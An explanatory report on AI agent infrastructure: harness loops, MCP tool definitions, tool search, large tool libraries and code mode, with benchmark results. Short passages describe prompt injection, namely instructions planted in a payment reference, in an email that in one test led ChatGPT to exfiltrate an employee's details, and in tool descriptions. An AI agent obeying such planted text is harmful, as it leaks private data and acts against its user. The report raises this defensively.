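# Agent infrastructure: how tools, memory and sandboxes extend what AI agents can do

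## What an agent is made of and what its action space means

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. On its own, a model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, treats some of that output as instructions to other programs, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. An agent's abilities therefore depend on the model, the programs the harness connects it to, what the harness stores between steps, and where any code runs.

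OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, are a current example. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Users can connect their email, calendar and files, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and a dot can sign in to websites and pay at a checkout if the user approves the purchase. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes how one tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he agreed. A chatbot running on the same model could have written the invoice on request, but it could not have discovered that the bill was missing or sent it.

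### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Suppose the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools (a name, a description and a parameter format for each), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model outputs an ordinary message to the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here the model calls the shell, the tool that runs commands on the computer, with a command that prints the README.

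The model runs nothing itself. The harness parses the call, executes the command, and appends both the call and its output to the prompt. It then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which now has the file's contents and can issue an edit. This loop can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a final message.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the central step in one line:

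a_t ~ π(· | c(s_t))

The state s_t is everything the run has accumulated by step t, including anything the agent has stored outside the conversation. The harness uses the function c to select and arrange the part of that state the model will receive. Given the text c(s_t), the model π assigns a probability to each possible output. The action a_t is sampled from that distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The harness executes a_t, collects the result o_t, and combines s_t, a_t and o_t into the next state.

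In this notation, the model receives c(s_t) and never s_t. If the agent reads a file at step 3 and the harness drops the contents at step 90 to save space, the model at step 91 has no trace of the file unless the remaining text refers to it. Zhang and colleagues go further and class error recovery as a property of the harness and not of the model, which seems too strong. The harness can control whether the model sees an error message, but the next action is still drawn from π, and a better model will more often draw a sensible one.

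Models process text as tokens, which are word pieces encoded as integers. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of 1.05 million tokens (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). Long runs can fill even a window this large, and most harnesses then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary.

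Cost is a tighter limit than the context window for many tasks, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. If each step of a 100-step run adds 2,000 tokens, the last prompt holds 200,000 tokens, but the prompts together come to about 10 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which reuses earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu's report for the United Nations University, cites the maker of the Manus agent for the figure that uncached input costs about ten times as much as cached input. Tool definitions sit near the start of the prompt, so changing the list of tools in the middle of a conversation breaks the match, which Bolin names as one cause of expensive cache misses. Harness designers therefore have a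 financial reason to choose the agent's tools at the start and keep them unchanged.

### The harness and its surroundings

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness by function. One part converts raw material such as screenshots, logs and web pages into input the model can use, and another decides what goes into the context and when. A control loop schedules steps, retries and stopping. An action interface maps the model's output onto operations that software can execute. The harness also keeps a store of files, plans and past steps, and has a layer for checks and permissions that can block actions the model proposes. These parts overlap a good deal in working systems. Memory, for instance, involves both the store and the part that decides what to retrieve from it.

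Liu separates the harness from the environment and the platform, which people often confuse with it. The environment is where the agent acts, and the platform is the channel through which a company delivers the agent. For a dot, the environment includes the user's inbox and shop websites, and the platform is ChatGPT. The harness is the software in between that turns model output into a sent email, or holds it back until the user approves it.

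Guo and colleagues count a program that calls a language model as an agent only if it adjusts its behaviour to feedback from the environment. A script that has a model write a reminder to every customer on the thirtieth day after billing, and then stops, is not an agent by this definition.

### Action space and reach

An agent's action space is the set of actions its harness lets the model issue at a given step. The agent's reach is what those actions, alone or in sequence, can read or change in the world. Judging an agent's reach by its action space often gives a badly wrong result.

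The tool list that Bolin prints for Codex shows why. It includes a shell, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and a weather lookup, which takes a latitude and a longitude. Through the shell, the model can delete a folder, install a program, copy a file to another machine, or write new software and run it. The weather tool can only return forecasts. An agent with the weather tool and fifty other read-only lookups, for things like stock levels, exchange rates and train times, would have a far larger action space by number of tools than an agent with only the shell, but it couldn't alter any records. The agent with the shell could do nearly anything the computer's user can.

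A tool's reach also depends on facts outside its definition. The same shell tool can reach only a few folders in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limits on files and network, but on an administrator's laptop it can reach every system whose password is saved there. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the built-in shell but not tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Someone told only that the agent is "sandboxed" could easily overestimate how confined it is.

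An agent's action space also includes sequences of tool calls. A tool that reads customer files and a tool that posts to a public web page are each ordinary, but an agent that has both can publish the customer files.

An agent's action space can change from one step to the next. When a dot looks for useful work in the background, OpenAI restricts its connected-app tools to reading, Engadget reports, so the model can't send a message or control the browser at those steps. More actions become available once the user has asked for something. Users can also write rules for which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take at all, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. An action that needs approval is still in the action space, because the model can issue it, but it takes effect only if a person agrees. The closest established term to "reach"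 is Liu's "tool blast radius", which concerns the damage an agent can do when it has shells, files or message channels without enough limits. Reach is broader because it also covers what the agent can read and the useful things it can do.

### One task under three tool sets

The owner of a small design studio asks an agent to chase overdue invoices. In each version of this example, the model is the same and only the tools differ.

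With no tools, the loop runs once. The model can write a polite reminder and a firmer one for later, and suggest a timetable. It can also adapt the letter to each unpaid invoice if the owner pastes in a list, but it cannot look up who owes money. Its mistakes are confined to the text, such as an invented invoice number or a late-payment charge that the contract does not allow. They reach a customer only if the owner copies them into an email and sends it.

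The agent can do more with read-only access to the accounts, through tools that list invoices, list payments and look up a customer. The model calls the first tool and gets back 140 invoices, 19 of them past due. It checks these against the payments, finds that four customers paid under the wrong reference, and looks up contact details for the rest. The owner receives a list of fifteen debts sorted by age and amount, with a draft letter for each, so most of the clerical work is done.

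The new tools also bring new errors. If the payments tool returns only the latest hundred entries, a customer who paid in the spring may appear to still owe money. The agent may also read more than the job needs, such as bank details, which then stay in the context and can end up in a draft. A customer could type an instruction into a payment reference, telling the agent to leave them off the list. This is a small case of prompt injection, which means planting text to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. Still, the ledger doesn't change, and nothing leaves the studio unless the owner sends it, apart from what the harness sends to the model's provider.

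The agent can finish the job with two more tools, one to search the studio's mailbox and one to send email from its address. It can see that one customer disputed the bill a month ago and leave that case to the owner. It can write to the other fourteen, read their replies, resend an invoice that went missing, and report at the end of the week who has promised to pay.

Every error from the read-only version can now reach people outside the business. The customer who paid in the spring gets a demand for payment, and a wrong address sends one client's balance to another. The agent might also offer an unauthorised discount, or threaten legal action against a client the owner wants to keep. If the run stops halfway and restarts without a record of what it sent, some customers get the letter twice. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents.

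The mailbox also lets strangers put text into the agent's context. @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法* (2026), a Japanese article on OpenAI's security work, describes a 2025 test in which a user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's email. One message contained planted instructions to collect an employee's details and send them elsewhere, and ChatGPT complied half the time. Newer models may well do better, but the studio's agent has the same combination of tools, one that reads private records and one that sends messages. An attacker could also exploit the password-reset links for the studio's other services that arrive in the mailbox. The agent has no browser to open them, but it could forward them.

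Going from three tools to five extended the agent's reach from one accounting system to anybody with an email address, and possibly to services the owner never connected. Replacing the sending tool with one that only saves drafts would undo most of this. The owner would have to press "send" fourteen times but would still save nearly as much work. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends much the same arrangement, in which the dot drafts and the user approves the exact wording and recipients. However, a written rule is weaker than a missing tool because it depends on the agent following it.

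### How agents came by their tools

The pattern of alternating thought and action goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. They prompted a language model to write a line of reasoning, issue an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result and continue. In 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services, and then function calling, which let developers describe their own functions to a model and get back a call in a fixed format. Each connection still needed its own code until late 2024, when Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program offer tools and data to any agent that connects to it. Agents that operate ordinary software came soon after. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) described an agent that worked from screenshots and used the same buttons and text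 fields as people. Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a single agent with a browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive.

In the workflows popular in 2023 and 2024, Liu writes, the developer fixed the sequence of steps and the model filled in some of them. As models got better at planning, developers increasingly left the sequence to the model and worked on the conditions under which it runs. By 2026, "harness" had become the common word for this layer, largely through AI companies' engineering posts. Guo and colleagues credit the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and OpenAI with establishing the term. Benchmark reports still often use "scaffold" instead.

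## Finding and calling tools in large tool libraries

The design studio's agent had five tools, few enough for every definition to fit in the model's context. An agent that works across a company's code, chat, ticketing and monitoring systems can easily have a hundred, and a cloud provider's catalogue has thousands. With that many tools, the harness has to choose which ones to show the model, and the model has to pick the right one from many similar ones.

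### One call from start to finish

In the current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the parameter format in a tool's definition is an input schema, a formal list of the parameters, their types and the ones the caller must supply. The studio's invoice lookup might have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "List the studio's invoices. Returns number, client, amount and due date.",
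  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["open", "paid"]},
      "due_before": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["status"]
  }
}
```

Before using a tool, the model sees only its name, description and schema, not the code behind it. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the model as picking the most probable tool given the user's request and the names, descriptions and schemas it sees. Two tools that run identical code can therefore have very different chances of being selected.

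To use the lookup, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments, here `status` as "open" and `due_before` as "2026-12-05". After the harness allows the call, the program that hosts the tool checks the arguments against the schema. The call fails if `status` is missing or has a value the schema doesn't list, such as "overdue". If the arguments pass, the program queries the accounts and returns text or structured data.

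A failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, or the request is too malformed to process, the server returns a protocol error. If something goes wrong inside the tool, such as an outage in the service behind it, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and a message. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date with a message that the date must be in the future, along with today's date, so the model can correct the date and call again. Harnesses should show the model such messages, but passing on protocol errors is optional because the model can rarely fix them. In the protocol's own TypeScript library, the model never sees a protocol error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. Invalid arguments used to be protocol errors, but the maintainers made them tool errors so that models could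 correct their own mistakes without a person stepping in, according to Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*.

Validation catches only errors that violate the schema. If the model writes "2025-12-05" by mistake, the date is correctly formatted and the call succeeds, but the list leaves out a year of unpaid bills. The harness cannot flag this, and the model will detect the error only if it recognizes that the list is unexpectedly short.

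### The Model Context Protocol

Before there was a common standard, connecting M agents to N tools could take as many as M × N separate adapters. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), an account of running MCP at Alibaba Cloud, points out that a common standard reduces this to M + N, because each agent and each tool needs to support the protocol only once.

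An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The harness runs an MCP client for each server it connects to. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the server's tool definitions, in several pages if there are many. When the model outputs a call, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments and receives the result, so the model does not contact the server directly.

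Several details of the specification matter more as libraries grow. Tool names have to be unique only within one server, so a harness connected to two servers that both offer a tool called `search` needs to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. Servers should list their tools in the same order every time, since changing the order would break the prompt cache. They may also return different lists to callers with different permissions, so a trainee's agent might never receive the definition of a tool that deletes projects.

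Until this year, a Model Context Protocol client and server began with a handshake and could then share a session, which made it hard for operators to spread traffic over many machines. The protocol's July release (2026) removed both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own version number and client identity, and any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must copy into later calls. The model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another, but in long runs a harness that summarises old conversation can lose it, leaving the model unable to reach the basket.

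The same release changed how a tool pauses to get input from the user. Previously the server had to keep a connection open while it waited. Now it responds to the call with a request for input, and the client asks the user and then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data.

Anthropic ran MCP until December 2025, when it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with Block and OpenAI. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers still control its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month at the time of the donation and close to half a billion a month by July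 2026. An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated builds, so the totals are a poor guide to the number of users.

Two Lead Maintainers have the final say on the Model Context Protocol. They are David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, whose appointment Soria Parra announced in Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026). The protocol's governance page lists six Core Maintainers below them, who meet every two weeks to vote on written proposals for changes. Seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer.

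The protocol specifies the format of a tool definition, but the server's developer chooses the wording. The protocol also doesn't limit how many servers a harness may connect to. A harness that loads every definition it receives runs into two problems.

### What a large library costs

Tool definitions take up space in the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of an agent connected to five workplace services. GitHub contributes 35 tools with about 26,000 tokens of definitions, Slack contributes 11 tools with 21,000 tokens, and three monitoring services add another 12 tools with 8,000 tokens. Together, the 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. Slack's tools average almost 2,000 tokens each and GitHub's about 740, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to how much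 context they use. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

The harness resends the 58 tool definitions on every turn, so the model reads 1.1 million tokens of definitions over 20 turns. Cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, which cuts the bill to the equivalent of about 160,000 tokens, but the definitions take up the same amount of the context window.

Li and colleagues measured how many cloud administration tools, which tend to have long schemas, fit in a model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 125 in its window of 200,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash could hold 774 in its window of a million. Alibaba Cloud's security service alone has more than 921 tools. Long prompts were also slow to process. Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its arguments with 120 tools loaded, and more than 200 seconds with 180.

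The second problem is that models confuse similar tools. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially with pairs such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Li and colleagues tested a Qwen model on ToolBench, a public test set, with every tool definition in the prompt. The model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a library of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a library of 640. In a separate measurement on cloud tools, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the library grew.

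In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) studied a harder case, an office assistant in commercial use with 584 tools. Many of the tools overlap because the assistant supports several email programs, project trackers and writing aids. Gillespie and Perry scored the model's choices using F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tools that suited the request) and recall (the share of suitable tools that the model chose). GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58% with 51 tools to 42% with all 584.

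Part of that fall comes from the scoring. As the library grew, the average number of suitable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, so a model that named one good tool lost recall even if the user would have been satisfied. Precision doesn't have this problem but still dropped from 68% to 60%, so I would treat that drop as the more reliable measure of confusion. The scores also cover only requests that describe a need without naming a tool, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". When the request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% at every size.

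As the library grew, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy in much the same way. Sonnet started with the highest accuracy and lost the most. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which probably start with higher accuracy, but results from three older models can't show whether the newer ones also lose less.

### How tool search works

Tool search lets the model look up tool definitions when it needs them. In Anthropic's version, the developer still registers every tool but marks most of them as deferred. The prompt then contains the definition of a search tool, which is about 500 tokens long, and the definitions of the three to five tools the agent uses most often.

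Suppose the user asks the agent to open a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. No loaded tool can do this, so the model calls the search tool with a query such as "github". The tool searches the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and returns references to the best matches, usually three to five. Anthropic's system adds the full definitions of these tools to the context, and the model calls the one it needs. The search takes one extra step. In Anthropic's illustration, the context used before any work begins falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The new definitions come after the cached start of the prompt, so the cache stays intact.

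The search can work in several ways. A pattern search finds tool names that contain a given string. BM25, a long-established formula for ranking text, scores each tool by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a separate model to turn the query and each tool description into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the tools closest to the query. It can match "chase late payers" to a payment-reminder tool whose description shares no words with the query, but it often fails to distinguish exact identifiers that a word search would match.

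Alibaba Cloud's system runs BM25 and embedding search side by side and merges the two rankings. Each tool's score is

score = 1/(c + r₁) + 1/(c + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two lists and c is a constant that stops the top places from dominating. With c at 60, a common choice, a tool that comes third in one list and fifth in the other scores 0.031. One that tops a single list and is missing from the other scores 0.016. The system returns the 15 highest scorers, and the model chooses among them.

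Anthropic reported large gains from tool search on its internal MCP tests. Claude Opus 4 went from 49% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or the size of the library, so the figures are hard to compare with other results. The gain shrank from 25 points for the older model to about 9 for the newer one, which scored higher without search than the older model did with it. The token savings don't depend on the model in this way and may be the more lasting benefit.

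Li and colleagues tested their combined search on a much larger library of 3,616 cloud tools, too many for the model they used to load at once. They compared it with RAG-MCP, which uses embeddings alone, and with ToolLLM, whose search model was trained on ToolBench.

| Search method | Needed tool among the 15 returned | Model selected the needed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Combined (Li and colleagues) | 98.2% | 81.6% |
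| Embeddings only (RAG-MCP) | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| Trained on ToolBench (ToolLLM) | 78.6% | 70.6% |

ToolLLM's search was nearly perfect on ToolBench itself, so a high score on a public test set is weak evidence of how well a search method will work on a company's own catalogue. Search also reduced selection time and token use. With 372 tools loaded in full, the model took 55.7 seconds on average to choose one and used 506,000 tokens. When search returned 15 candidates from a library of roughly a thousand tools, the model took 6.2 seconds and used 21,000 tokens.

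With tool search, a model can call only the tools already loaded at any one step, but it can load any other tool in the library a step later. Anyone deciding what the agent should be allowed to do therefore has to consider the whole library. Alibaba Cloud's system applies each user's permissions to searches as well as calls, so an agent can't find a tool that its user isn't allowed to run.

### Missing tools and crowded shortlists

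A model that chooses from a shortlist can succeed only if the shortlist contains a suitable tool. The chance of success is therefore

P(correct) = P(tool on the shortlist) × P(model picks it, given that it is there)

In Li and colleagues' largest test, the search left the needed tool off the shortlist in 1.8% of cases. In another 16.6%, the tool was on the shortlist but the model didn't choose it. Improving the search further could fix only the 1.8%.

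A small miss rate adds up over a long task. If a job needs five different tools and the search finds each one 98.2% of the time, it finds all five in about 91% of jobs, assuming the misses are independent. An agent in a loop can search again with different words. The greater danger is that the search returns a similar but wrong tool and the model uses it, such as one that searches archived invoices when the agent needed current ones.

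Searches can miss tools when a request has too little meaning to search on, as when a user pastes in only a server's ID number. Li and colleagues rewrote such requests using rules drawn from knowledge of the cloud products, and the accuracy of the recommended tools rose from 80.8% to 99.7%. A model also has to know that a tool might exist before it will look for one, so Anthropic recommends naming the available categories, such as Slack messages and Jira tickets, in the general instructions.

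Word matching did worse than no search on the office assistant's tools, because so many of them use the same vocabulary. With a BM25 shortlist of 20 tools, GPT-5.4 scored 32.8% on the full library, compared with 42.1% without search. An embedding shortlist of the same length raised the score to 52.5%. It still left out every suitable tool for about 9% of requests, but the share of requests that got at least one suitable tool rose from 69% to 80%. Gillespie and Perry also tested real requests from the assistant's users, which three linguists had labelled by hand. Scores were lower on these requests, but the shortlist helped more, raising GPT-5.4's score from 28% to 44%.

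To measure how much better search could help, Gillespie and Perry built ideal shortlists that contained every suitable tool, padded with random others up to 20. F1 on these shortlists was 79% for the smallest library and 69% for the largest. For the largest library, this was 16 points higher than with the embedding shortlist, which is the most that better search could gain. Better search can't recover the remaining 31 points, because the model missed some suitable tools or added wrong ones even when every suitable tool was on the shortlist. Real shortlists are probably harder, since a good search fills the spare places with tools that resemble the right one.

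That resemblance is one reason why a longer shortlist can lower accuracy. Each extra candidate raises the chance that the needed tool is present, but it also adds a plausible wrong answer and more text to read. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, offer a way to measure how much work a shortlist is doing. They compare the rate at which a search finds something useful, P_obs, with the rate for a random draw of the same size, P_rand:

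bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

If four of the 58 tools in Anthropic's library suit a task, five tools drawn at random would include at least one of them 31% of the time, so a search that returns five tools and always includes a suitable one scores about 1.7 bits. Twenty random tools would include one 83% of the time, so a search that always succeeds with twenty scores only 0.28 bits. When the harness shows all 58, success is certain and the score is zero.

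Repantis and colleagues conclude that showing a model every tool puts it in a "collapse zone", which claims too much. A harness that shows every tool isn't filtering, so its filter scores zero by definition, and that score doesn't measure how well the model chooses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.5% in Anthropic's tests without tool search. Repantis and colleagues' direct evidence comes from a test in which a language model sorted documents into categories with the help of retrieved examples. When they increased the number of examples from 10 to 100, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. They used 50 questions for each setting and did not test an agent with tools.

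Tests with actual tools suggest that the number of candidates has a milder effect. On the office assistant, F1 levelled off at 10 candidates, and Gillespie and Perry found no significant difference between 20 and 50. Li and colleagues found a sharp gain from 10 candidates to 15. Beyond that, the clearest drawback was the extra time and tokens, as 60 candidates took more than twice as long as 15 and used nearly four times the tokens. A shortlist of 15 to 20 seems a sensible default, but a developer with an unusual library should test which size works best.

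### Descriptions and worked examples

Search and selection both depend on tool definitions, and many definitions are poor. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 public MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them. In 3,449 servers, nearly a third, the descriptions gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns. They attribute this to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

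They then altered descriptions one property at a time and measured how models' choices changed. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, at 11.6 points, followed by accuracy at 8.8. When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one whose description met all the standards 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Honest developers can use this effect, but it also lets a server be chosen over a better one because of its wording alone, and an attacker can exploit it by planting instructions in a description.

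Gillespie and Perry found a much smaller effect. Adding examples, tags and fuller descriptions to the office assistant's tools changed F1 by less than one point. The two results are consistent if the main benefit comes from fixing wrong or missing descriptions. The office assistant's descriptions were probably sound already, and extra detail doesn't make two email tools less alike.

Worked examples help the model fill in parameters correctly once it has chosen a tool. Anthropic illustrates this with a tool that creates support tickets. Its schema requires a title and allows a due date, a reporter's ID and an escalation level, but it doesn't specify whether the date should be "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or that only critical bugs need an escalation level. Three sample calls in the definition show this: a critical bug with every field filled in, a feature request with a few, and a small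 internal task with only a title. In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. They also make each definition longer, which uses little extra context with tool search but a good deal without it.

### Tools offered and tools used well

A harness can offer more tools than a model can use well. Alibaba Cloud offers thousands, while the model chooses among 15. The number a model can use well depends on how similar the tools are, how clearly their definitions describe them, and how strong the model is. Six overlapping email tools may cause trouble when twenty unrelated lookup tools do not. A developer who wants a more capable agent can therefore add tools and have the model find most of them through search, or remove the ones that get in the way.

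Vercel, a web hosting company, took the second course with d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. In *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025), Andrew Qu, Vercel's chief of software, describes an agent with specialised tools for finding tables, planning queries, checking syntax and formatting results, and the code in the post lists 17 of them. His team replaced them with two, a shell for reading the files that document the company's data and a tool that runs the finished query. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, stayed the same. Success rose from 80% to 100%, average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use dropped by more than a third.

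On a test of five questions, the old agent answered four and the new one answered all five. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get five out of five about one time in three by luck. The new agent also took about 72% less time on average. On the old agent's worst question, it failed after 100 steps and 724 seconds, while the new one succeeded in 19 steps and 141 seconds. The team removed hand-written prompts and its own retrieval code along with the tools, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Qu adds that the approach worked only because the data files were already well documented.

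Vercel's follow-up, *Testing if bash is all you need*, limits the lesson further. On questions about structured data, an agent with a database query tool did far better than one with only a shell, and an agent with both scored 100%. The first experiment kept its query tool, so it didn't show that a shell alone was enough. Its shell could also do more than all the specialised tools it replaced, so removing them didn't reduce what the agent could do.

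## Code, the shell and the screen as general-purpose actions

Even a long list of tools covers only the operations that a developer anticipated. A tool that runs code lets the model write the operation it needs. Suppose the design studio's customers type their own payment references, such as "inv 1043", "Invoice #1043 thanks" and "1034", and none of the studio's tools can match these to invoices. With a code tool, the model can write a function that keeps only the digits and accepts two swapped digits if the amount agrees, then run it on every payment.

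A script also lets an agent combine many tool calls into one action. An ordinary action is a single tool name with a single set of arguments, so an agent with five tools has five kinds of action at each step. A script can repeat a call for every item in a list, pass one result into the next call, and decide what to do next based on the results. Ignoring the arguments, a script that makes 20 calls to five tools could follow about 95 trillion different sequences.

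A script that can call only the same five tools lets an agent run long sequences without making each call separately, and it adds exact computation between the calls. It does not give the agent access to any new system, because the agent could work through any of those orders one call at a time. The agent can reach more systems when its code can also open files, use the network or start other programs, as it can in an ordinary shell.

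An early example of this idea was CodeAct, a 2024 method that had agents act by writing Python instead of JSON, the structured text format of ordinary tool calls. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, summarise its result as up to 20% higher success on tasks with several tools, in 30% fewer turns.

### Code mode step by step

In code mode, the harness turns each tool definition into a function, the model writes a script that calls those functions, and only the script's output returns to the model. Anthropic calls its version programmatic tool calling. In its example, a manager asks which people in a department went over their third-quarter travel budget. The agent has separate tools for looking up a department's members, a person's expenses for a quarter, and the travel limit for a job level.

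With ordinary calls, the model receives a list of 20 people. It then looks up each person's expenses, and every lookup returns between 50 and 100 lines for flights, hotels, meals and receipts. More than 2,000 lines end up in the context, and the model has to work out 20 totals in text, without a calculator. Issuing all 20 lookups in one turn saves time, but the lines still enter the context.

In code mode, the developer first marks the three tools as callable from code. The model then issues one action, a script, which in simplified form might look like this:

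```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

The script runs in a sandbox and pauses at each call while the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the script. The last line prints the two or three people who overspent, with their totals and limits, and only this output enters the model's context. Anthropic puts the output at about one kilobyte and the raw data at 50 kilobytes in one place and 200 in another.

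Token use falls by less on most tasks. On complex research tasks, Anthropic's average fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. The reduction was probably smaller because research requires the model to read much of what it retrieves. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

Code mode works badly when the model needs to see the intermediate data. The travel script adds up whatever the expenses tool returns. If a refund appears as a positive amount, or a laptop is filed under travel, the total is wrong, and a model that reads only the final list cannot detect the error. Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calls when the model should reason about every result, and for quick lookups, where writing a script adds more overhead than it removes.

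### Whether models can write the calls

Patel and colleagues gave 14 models the same 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard test of tool calling, once with JSON calls and once with scripts. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, and Python rejected the result. Those losses made the average across all 14 models slightly lower with scripts (77.0%) than with JSON calls (78.6%).

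Scripts helped most when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in JSON on tasks with up to 70 calls, but always left some out on tasks with 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in JSON, so the limit comes from the model and not from JSON. For fewer than about 26 calls, scripts used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing them are longer.

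The tools in this test were stand-ins that returned only the arguments they received. Patel and colleagues therefore measured whether models could write correct calls, and no script had to process a real result.

### The November 2026 study

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested code mode on whole tasks. Rai, an independent researcher, pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance so that the analysis couldn't be chosen to suit the results. The agents used three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and Nemotron-3-Nano, and worked in a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools for things such as billing, chat, calendars and support tickets. The 119 test tasks came from 21 templates, which included chains of lookups, totals over invoices and logs, and conditional actions. A program judged success by inspecting the simulated systems at the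 end.

Rai compared four main configurations:

- Plain calls: the harness loaded all 42 definitions, and the model made JSON calls.
- Router with JSON calls: a small separate model, the router, read the task and picked a few tools, and the agent saw only those.
- Code mode: the model could search for tools and run up to three scripts per task.
- Router with code mode: the router picked the tools, and the model called them from scripts.

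The table gives the success rate for each, with tokens per task in brackets.

| Model | Plain calls | Router, JSON calls | Code mode | Router, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.7% (26,602) | 82.4% (15,099) | 99.2% (4,362) | 98.3% (5,703) |
| Gemma | 86.6% (16,779) | 86.6% (10,439) | 89.1% (5,112) | 93.3% (3,921) |
| Nemotron | 36.1% (74,608) | 56.3% (35,547) | 55.5% (7,553) | 67.2% (9,867) |

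Compared with plain calls, code mode raised success by 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 points for Nemotron, and cut their token use by 84% and 90% respectively. Gemma used 70% fewer tokens, but its 2.5-point gain in success was too small to distinguish from chance.

The main measure combined success with cost:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

Under this formula, 10,000 extra tokens cancel out a ten-point gain in success rate. Code mode raised Qwen's U by 0.364, of which about 0.135 came from a higher success rate and 0.222 from using fewer tokens. Success rates alone are a better guide for readers who care little about token use. For Qwen and Nemotron, code mode stayed ahead under all five sets of weights that Rai tried.

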